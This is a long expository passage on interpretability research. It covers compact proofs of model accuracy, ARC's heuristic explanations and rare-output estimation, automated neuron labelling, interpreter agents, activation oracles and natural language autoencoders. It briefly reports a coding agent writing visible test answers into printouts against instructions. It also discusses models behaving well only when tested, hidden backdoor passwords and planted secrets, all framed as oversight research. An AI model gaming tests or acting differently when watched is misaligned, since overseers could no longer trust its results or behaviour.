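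The argument that gave the loose bound of 20 on the three-neuron network's output was a small proof of this kind. Someone who notices that A and B are never active together can prove the true maximum of 10, because C is then either 0.5A or 2B, and neither can exceed 10.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied this connection in 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random start to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Given 12, 7, 50 and 31, a model should answer 50. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model over all 16,777,216 possible inputs (64⁴). They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

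The most obvious proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations, and the researchers had enough computing power to do it for at most four numbers.

To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the models solve the task. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so if the input contains 50 and 49, 50 gets about 77% of the attention the two share. The model then copies the number that gets the most attention, and the numbers' order in the input hardly matters.

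One proof needs only part of this account. Because of the way attention combines numbers, a model that is right on certain simple lists must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the list 12, 7, 50, 31, the proof only has to check lists that also have 50 as their largest number and 31 at the end, and that contain at most one other number, either 12 or 7. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than testing every input, and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

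Shorter proofs use more of the account and guarantee less. The last column below shows how many numbers one would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are correct. The operation counts and the figures in the last column are rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
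| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ (1.1 billion) |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ (16,000) |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,000) |
| Also simplify the attention pattern | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% | 2¹² (4,000) |

### Shorter proofs took more insight

Testing every input can prove how a network behaves without requiring any understanding of it. But to write a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues needed to know more about the mechanism. The parts they could not shorten seemed to be those they didn't understand, such as exactly how the model copies a number.

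The accuracy of the explanation also mattered. Some proofs treated attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is nearly but not exactly true. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted this description more closely. Yip and colleagues similarly used their account of the pizza network, described earlier, to bound a layer's error without testing every input.

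This evidence comes from a toy task, and Gross and colleagues call some of it suggestive. Still, it weakens the idea that proofs could replace explanations altogether. A short proof of a network's behaviour probably contains some of the same information as a good explanation. But a machine could find and use that information without putting it in a form people can read, so a person might check the result without gaining any of the insight behind it.

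*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs to grade explanations. A program receives a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and uses the explanation to prove the best bound it can. Better explanations should give tighter bounds with less computation. This method relies less on human intuition, since a vague or false explanation won't produce a good bound, however convincing it sounds.

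The method has difficulty with the parts of a network that the explanation leaves out, because a proof has to allow for the largest error they could cause. Suppose 100 small errors each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Unless a proof establishes that they cancel, it has to allow for a total of 1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each step of the attention calculation separately. The actual error was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. In a network with many layers, the worst case can grow at every layer.

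### Guessing instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Jacob Hilton works, funded the research on compact proofs but doesn't expect provable guarantees to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* says proof is too strict a standard, because it is very hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but mathematicians expect it because they have no reason to think any digit is more common than the others.

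ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. It assumes that the parts of a network have no special relationship until a person or program finds one, and then revises the estimate. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. The basic assumption is the presumption of independence, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in a 2022 paper:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

E stands for the average over all inputs. X is 1 when a certain neuron fires and 0 otherwise, and Y is defined the same way for a second neuron. If the first fires on 10% of inputs and the second on 5%, the estimate from the formula is that both fire on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of inputs. From these two percentages alone, we can prove only that the true figure lies between 0% and 5%.

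Suppose a search shows that the second neuron takes its input from the first and never fires without it. The estimate then rises to 5%. If the two neurons instead reacted to opposite signs, like A and B in the three-neuron network, the estimate would fall to zero. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can be overturned by later discoveries, so its quality depends on how well people have searched for reasons to revise it.

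ARC tried this on the models that pick the largest of four numbers, estimating the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

### Measuring how much is left to explain

ARC also proposes a way to score explanations, which it calls surprise accounting. Its example is a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates, with eight inputs that can each be true or false. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 possible inputs. ARC measures how surprising this is in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. An explanation should reduce the surprise, but it has to pay for any coincidences that it points out itself:

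total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss that came up true, so the total is 256 bits. An explanation can start with the final gate, an OR gate, which outputs true for three quarters of random inputs. It could have been an AND gate, so specifying OR takes one bit. The 256 outputs are now less surprising, and the total falls to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 107.25 bits.

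A second pattern is in how the NOT gates in the circuit's top and bottom halves match up. It makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of a true output from 75% to about 78%. But describing the pattern takes another 15 bits, so the total hardly changes, at 107.17 bits.

The final pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together with the NOT gates, this makes the bottom half the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always true, so the OR gate that combines them always outputs true. Describing this pattern takes 7 more bits, bringing the total to 23, and nothing is left to explain.

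The second pattern saved less than a tenth of a bit, but the complete explanation depends on it. A search program that kept only changes with a large immediate benefit might never find that explanation.

Surprise accounting resembles Gauderis and colleagues' description length, except that it has no penalty for concepts unfamiliar to the reader. A table of answers even counts as an explanation if a network has only memorised facts and nothing else gives a lower total. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC says that finding an explanation people can understand is likely to be significantly harder than finding any explanation at all. For GPT-3, ARC imagines an explanation of a single behaviour with up to 175 billion numbers, as many as the model has weights. Nobody could read it, but a program might be able to find it by searching while the model was being trained.

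### Outputs too rare to observe

Such explanations could be used to predict rare failures. If a chatbot answers a billion messages and one in 100 million leads to a disaster, about ten disasters will occur. A developer who tested 65,536 random messages would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several ways to estimate how likely a model is to produce a given rare token. They used three small transformers and eight kinds of random text, including strings of English words and fragments of computer code. For each combination of model and text, they chose 256 tokens that the model would rarely produce next, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion texts, then limited each method to 65,536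 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which tests more of the texts that cause the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one text in a million causes the output, and the tester changes the mix so that half the texts do. Those texts are now 500,000 times as common, so each counts as 1/500,000. The other half count as zero, so the average over the whole mix is one in a million, the correct probability.

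Another method, which followed ARC's approach, recorded the activations just before the output instead of looking for such texts. It split each record into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent, so it could combine any first part with any second part. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion combinations, and the method counted how many of these would produce the rare token.

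Importance sampling was more accurate than ARC's method, which in turn was more accurate than a simple curve fit. The curve fit was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. On this test, looking for examples of the failure worked better than estimating it from the model's internals.

Wu and Hilton still think the second approach is worth developing, because in some cases nobody can find an example. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 scrambled bits. No computer can find a text that gives a particular result, but the chance that a random text will do so is easy to estimate, at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A tester would face the same difficulty with a model that had a secret password for unlocking bad behaviour. Training a model to lower the estimate could also be a new way to make failures rarer.

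*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no example and estimates a probability of zero. ARC's method tends to overestimate the probability, because two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y be the square of X. Their correlation is zero, but combining them as if they were independent would produce cases with X = 0 and Y = 1, which never occur. If such impossible combinations trigger the rare output, the estimate is too high.

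The paper proposes reaching a rare output in stages. If one text in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, six stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million.

All these experiments concern a single token of output. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about probably involve long texts or actions in the world.

### Doing better than sampling

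In November 2025, Eric Neyman reported in *ARC progress update* that ARC had reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, which means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some method that uses the network's structure instead of sampling is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. By that definition, an analysis could succeed even if nobody could read the result.

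The reason to avoid sampling is that a model might behave well whenever it appears to be undergoing a test. Such a model would mislead a developer who assumed that untested behaviour was like tested behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by an ARC researcher on ARC's website, explains that a "mechanistic" method never makes this assumption about the whole network or any part of it.

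He illustrates the difference with prime factors. Suppose every number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three prime factors and scores −1. To estimate the average score, we check 1,000 numbers at random and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar and gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic method assumes that the unchecked numbers cancel out, since there is no reason to expect otherwise, and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The second estimate is much closer to the truth, because the two kinds of number are almost equally common.

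ARC has shown that a method of this sort can work for some neural networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each when the inputs follow a bell curve. For a single ReLU neuron whose input has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a formula gives the average activation exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. ARC's method applies similar formulas layer by layer, tracking the average, the spread and finer details of how the activations are distributed.

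*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to make the estimate "without running the model even once". The estimate was more accurate than sampling across computing budgets that varied by a factor of ten million, and in some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was larger for rare outputs. ARC has since developed related methods for several other mathematical problems, described in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. It is also running a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on its algorithms for networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

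But these networks had not been trained. The presumption of independence suits them because their random weights have no hidden pattern for a search to miss. Training creates such patterns, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the methods must handle trained networks to be of any practical use. They are still far from that. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a model with 432 weights from *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained models.

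### Finding the patterns

To work on a trained network, an estimator would need information about the patterns training created. ARC has long regarded finding these patterns as the main technical risk of its plan, and in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* it admits there is no simple reason to expect success.

One difficulty is that an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but some regularities in what happens on the grid might depend on a complicated pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that such a pattern matters only if it appears often. In that case, a program can find it by examining random grids, which takes no more computation than running the game.

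A more serious objection comes from cryptography. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, no analysis of the finished network would help. ARC therefore wants to observe the training and record each pattern as it forms. It assumes that whenever a network does something very unlikely by ARC's estimates, there is a reason that someone could find. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a type of random network for studying a formal version of this assumption.

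ARC doesn't yet know what form a recorded pattern should take. AlphaZero's training program is short but far too slow to serve as an explanation, so the *Mike's-Eye View* suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last, though it calls many of these ideas "half-baked". ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and the researcher says continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the research programme "an ambitious bet".

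### Facts that have no explanation

Some of what a network has learned may have no explanation inside the network. If a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it does so because people wrote this in its training data. The history of France explains why they did, but that history isn't in the weights. ARC calls such facts empirical regularities. Its overview, *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the example of how much more a queen is worth than a pawn in chess, which may have no explanation beyond the results of many games.

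An explanation of a language model would have to take a great many facts like these for granted. Critics ask where this should stop. If an explanation can accept without a reason that the model says "Paris", it might also accept that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. It would then miss a model that was only pretending to behave well, which is the case ARC most wants to detect.

ARC lists this problem as unsolved. Part of its answer is that an explanation needs to be good only where it matters for a possible catastrophe, so the search should concentrate there. The *Mike's-Eye View* adds that training has shaped a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped facts about the world that way. It should therefore be safe to learn about the world from samples, for example by counting how many users ask for help with homework, as long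 as one doesn't learn about the model that way.

This works well when the facts about the world are separate from the model. If the inputs follow a bell curve whose centre is unknown, we can estimate the centre from samples and calculate the model's average output from its weights. But a language model's weights contain millions of facts about the world, mixed in with whatever else it has learned. The search would still have to tell apart patterns that training copied from the world and patterns that only make the model look good.

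## What happens when AI systems do the interpreting?

ARC's plan needs a program that can find the patterns training leaves in a large model, and nobody has one yet. Other researchers have used language models to look at what activates a neuron, guess what the neuron does and test the guess, which people used to do by hand. A language model can repeat this for hundreds of thousands of neurons. If interpretability is slow because people lack time and patience, this should solve the problem. But if some of what a network does can't be captured in an explanation that people can read, an AI system that writes the same kind of explanation won't capture it either.

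### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. A program runs GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and, for each neuron, picks the 20 that activate it most. GPT-4 reads these passages and the neuron's activation on each token, then writes a short label. A second copy of GPT-4 receives only the label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

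Suppose a neuron's activations on the four tokens of "flights to South Korea" are 0, 0, 2 and 10. If the second copy of GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 1 and 5, the label gets a perfect score of 1. This is because the score is a correlation, which measures how closely two lists rise and fall together, regardless of scale. Predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 1 would give the label a score of 0.06.

Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported in its announcement that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring 0.8 or more, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". (The 1.7% mentioned earlier must come from a lower cut-off.) GPT-4's labels were also worse than human-written ones, and scores were lower for larger models.

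These figures are now out of date. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used in 2026 wrote much better descriptions, and labelling has become cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, or less than a tenth of a cent each, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. What the score rewards still matters, because later systems use similar scores.

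Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that GPT-4 had scored at 0.8 or higher, the top 0.6% of the collection, on new sentences. When a phrase fitted a neuron's label, the neuron fired 64% of the time. When a neuron fired, the phrase fitted its label 50% of the time. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, labels with higher scores were not more accurate.

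The scoring procedure explains how this can happen. It used ten passages per neuron, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows only if a passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will, so the wrong label almost always gets full marks. A label scores well if it covers the neuron's strongest responses, and being too broad hardly lowers its score.

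Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL used the neurons as their labels suggested. For a neuron labelled "years", they could give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that it did, for any of the concepts they tried. Bills and colleagues had proposed a causal test of their own, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

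ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A label scores 1 if replacing the real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations preserve the output no better than a constant would. This score takes much more computation than a correlation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation.

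They also raised the scores by explaining directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the label better, and repeated the process. In one layer, the average score was 0.718 for these directions, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The search was for directions that GPT-4 can describe in a sentence, so the higher score is little evidence of how much of the layer such sentences would cover.

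### Agents that design experiments

GPT-4 could only label the passages it received, but an interpreter agent chooses what to look at next. Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built MAIA, an early interpreter agent for image models, in 2024. It could generate a picture, edit it and check how a neuron's response changed. For example, if a neuron seemed to detect dogs, MAIA could remove the dog from the picture and leave the lawn.

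Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave a newer agent a harder job. They told it which components made up a circuit, and it had to find out what each one does. They used six circuits that other researchers had already explained in published papers. GPT-2 uses one of them to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each circuit has 8 to 64 components, mostly attention heads, which are units in a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

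The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that Anthropic has since improved on. In each round, it read the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It could see which tokens a head attends to, translate a layer's activations into likely next words, or replace a component's output with its output for a different sentence. It also wrote its own test sentences. For instance, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to check whether a head was specific to sentences about giving. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions with those in the original papers.

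The agent's descriptions agreed with the published ones fairly often, though rarely in full. A simpler system that received one batch of experimental results, and could not follow up on them, did about as well. Either the agent's experiments added nothing, or the comparison could not detect what they added.

Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison, including that some of the published answers were doubtful. One paper had described a head in Pythia-160M, a small model, as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would score lower because its answer differed from the published one.

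Claude could also give some of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the "Mary and John" circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described what each one does. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the original paper on the circuit. During the analysis, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided that paper's terms, although the simpler system once called a head a "name mover", as the paper does. For another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude showed no sign of recalling the original paper but guessed a similar algorithm. Since researchers have explained few circuits in detail, a model trained on the field's literature has a good chance of guessing right.

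To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Performance hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially. A system working from memory alone would not have got worse, so the experiments did matter. Below 0.7, Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have detected the real pattern despite the noise.

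They propose an evaluation that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights that determine where a head looks, then separately those that determine what it copies, and used the average change in the predictions as the distance between the two heads. A good grouping puts nearby heads together. To measure this, they compared each head's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b:

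s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head at distance 0.2 from its own group and 0.4 from the next scores 0.5, and a head in the wrong group scores below zero. On the five circuits tested this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, which is better than random but usually worse than the experts' scores. Its best attempt beat the experts on three circuits, though it had many attempts at each.

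This test can run on any model without a person reading anything. But it only checks whether heads belong together. An agent that grouped four heads correctly but described their function wrongly would still get full marks. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

### Planting the answer

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to build something with a known property and see whether the system finds it. MAIA's developers made artificial neurons with known labels. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to those from an older, single-step method, and slightly preferred MAIA's to descriptions written by people. Atkinson and Feucht also describe a test in which Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues used artificial functions that each measured how close a text was to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". The team's system recovered the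 right description for 88% of the functions. Atkinson and Feucht suspect this result is too favourable, because the system's example texts came from the same collection as the phrases.

Researchers can also plant a property in a whole language model. They trained each model in one set of 20 to help the user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning data contained the word. To read such secrets, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the studied model with extra training. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. A program scales the studied model's activations to match the oracle's own, then adds them to the oracle's activations at the placeholder positions.

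The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about a conversation's hidden instructions ("What is the assistant's tone?"), some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to give the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Although none of the examples involved a model with a secret, the oracle was right 21% of the time when Karvonen and colleagues asked about the secret word, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. For models that followed hidden instructions in Base64, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

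Being right 21% of the time still means being wrong about four times in five. On one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that ignored the activations and had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". Oracles are more convenient, though, because the earlier methods needed tuning for each task and an oracle needs only a question.

Tests with planted secrets show that an oracle can find information that is neither published nor in the prompt. But people can plant only what they can describe, and improving the oracle doesn't change that. A test that uses the word "moon" as the secret can't show how an AI analyst would handle a concept that has no word.

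### Turning activations into English

An oracle's training requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. Their method uses two language models, both adapted from the one they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it in English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor succeed. They measure success by:

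fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. The two models first learn from text summaries that Claude wrote, and a penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to that style. Without such measures, the two models could develop a code that people can't read.

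The descriptions have still led to discoveries that people could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. In a test with a planted fault, agents that could use the method were better at finding why a model misbehaved than agents that could not, and they sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the fault.

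The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the themes are usually right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as the test at all. A description can identify an activation without containing anything true about it. If such a pair were trained on the three-neuron network, the verbaliser might write "warm, 4" for an input of 4 and "cold, 6" for an input of −6. The reconstructor would learn to turn these descriptions back into the activations (8, 0) and (0, 3) without error, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network is about temperature.

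This matters most for claims nobody can check against the text. One such claim is that Claude suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this claim appeared in the descriptions more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. So the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would behave the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

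### How to check a translation

A stronger check is to intervene on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 began a couplet about a carrot, the verbaliser's description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a mouse rhyme. The edit tested a prediction about the model, based on the English text, that could have failed. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but think they leave open what kind of state is involved.

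Another check uses facts that researchers know but the model does not normally report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used blog posts by people of known age, extracts from books of known date, and English essays by people with nine different native languages. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to work out these facts either from the text or from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, so they must have contained correct information that the model had but did not use when it read the text.

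It can be hard to tell whether information in a description came from the studied model or from the verbaliser, which is also a capable language model. If an activation represents the question "What is 17 × 24?", the verbaliser could do the multiplication itself and report that the studied model is thinking of 408. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which descriptions drew on the verbaliser's own processing. Planted secrets help distinguish the two sources, because if a secret exists only in the studied model's weights, the verbaliser could not work it out from the prompt. They are also practical to test, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a verbaliser and reconstructor trained for one model still work well on lightly retrained versions of it.

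Other researchers have changed the procedure to make it harder for the interpreting model to invent content. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model turns the activation into text without seeing the questions, and another answers them from that text alone, so the wording of a question can't influence the text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a fixed list of candidate concepts and swaps in an activation from somewhere else. If the ranking of the candidates stays the same, it did not come from the activation.

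None of these checks helps when an answer is too vague to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) reports that when researchers tested oracles for Qwen3 on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, which an oracle fails to mention even when the activations contain them. An auditor who asked about deception and got "no" would therefore first have to establish that the oracle can report deception when it is present.

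### Models built for AI readers

If AI systems are to read models, engineers could build models that suit them. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* with programs that predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and location. Such programs are far simpler than language models. A coding agent (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex) repeatedly rewrote a short Python program that fits a model to the data, makes predictions and prints a description of the fitted model. After each change, the agent saw how well the program predicted on 65 data sets and how readable the printout was, and tried to improve both.

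Readability here means that another language model, usually GPT-4o, can answer questions about the fitted model from the printout alone. Suppose the printout is:

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

One test might be to find the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other variables are 0 (5.97). Another might be to find the x₀ that would give a prediction of 8.95 (3). Other tests are to identify which variable matters most, or what happens when one changes. Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests and withheld 157 from the coding agent to use at the end.

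Before this work, the most accurate models were hard to read. The best predictor, a neural network called TabPFN, passed only 17% of the tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much worse. Nine runs of the procedure produced 467 new models, some of which were both accurate and readable. One, HingeEBM, predicted nearly as well as TabPFN and passed 71%. Giving four AI data analysts access to a selection of the new models improved their reports on 13 real data sets by 8% to 73%, as judged by GPT-4o against analyses by human experts. Recommending older packages of readable models had little effect.

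The coding agent wrote the answers to the 43 visible tests into some models' printouts, despite an instruction not to. Those models did much worse on the hidden tests.

A subtler problem is that the printout may not match the calculation. HingeEBM prints a single slope for each variable, but the model uses lines that bend. Suppose its prediction starts at 0 and rises by 1 for each unit of x up to 5, then by 3 for each unit after that. A printed slope of 2 is right at x = 10, where both give 20, but at x = 5 it gives 10 and the model gives 5. A printout that leads to wrong answers scores worse on the tests, but the tests use artificial data and cover only the questions their designers thought to ask. As with explanations written for people, an equation printed for a machine can be readable without being faithful to the model.

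Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can read the new models, and they say it is unclear how well their score reflects that. Judging by the printouts, people often could. The agents limited the number of variables, used two-level decision trees, or reduced a model to one line of algebra. Older models whose printouts grow with the data scored worst, apparently because GPT-4o had trouble with long printouts, much as a person would. Repeating the scoring with the newer GPT-5.4 gave similar results (a correlation of 0.83). A future AI reader that could use a table with a million rows might remove the pressure to keep printouts short, and models designed for it could become unreadable to people, though that has not happened here.

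### Why the output is still in words

AI systems have removed the limit on how much interpreting people can do by hand. Nobody has to label 307,200 neurons or sit through 14 experiments for each attention head. But these systems still give their results in words, as a label, a hypothesis, an answer or a paragraph of English. Even while a natural language autoencoder is training, when no person reads the descriptions, one of its two networks passes them to the other in English. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a chat assistant that runs interpretability tools and explains their charts in conversation.

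Developers deliberately chose to have AI systems give their interpretations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, says that earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Words also suit the AI systems doing the interpreting, since they are language models. However, OpenAI listed, among the limits of its neuron labels, that a neuron might represent a concept that people don't understand or have no words for. An AI system that must answer in a short English phrase can't report such a concept, even if it could detect it.

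English is also imprecise for concepts people do have. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003, and that explanations "often need their own explanations". They suggest a programming language might be a better medium. A program would be more exact than a sentence and could be much longer. A person could still follow a short program.

An AI analyst would bypass the human-readable account if it reported its findings in a form nobody could follow and those findings led to better predictions or control than the best readable account did. Somebody would have to compare the two on the network itself, because otherwise an unreadable finding might just be badly written.

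No result so far meets this standard for a large trained model. The linear probes described earlier come close, since they recognise harmful requests better than readable features do, but people had chosen what to look for and labelled the examples. ARC's estimates beat sampling without an explanation in words, but the networks had random weights. Haklay and colleagues' swapping test also needs no explanation in words, but it evaluates an analysis instead of producing one.

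Natural language autoencoders would allow a direct test of whether requiring readable text limits the analysis. Researchers could remove the penalty that keeps the descriptions in English, let the two networks develop any code, and train an auditing agent to use it. If that agent found planted faults that an agent with English descriptions missed, and the code was no longer than the English, then the requirement was limiting the analysis. The English descriptions leave 20–40% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so there is room for improvement, but nobody knows yet whether the unexplained part contains anything useful to an auditor.

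## What would count as understanding without a human-readable explanation?

An agent that finds planted faults by reading a code no person can follow is useful, but people would disagree about whether it understands the network or has only become good at finding faults, because they disagree about what understanding requires. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several requirements, most of which don't mention words or human readers. We can try them on the three-neuron network, where we already know the right account is that the network removes the sign of its input.

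### Prediction, intervention and usefulness

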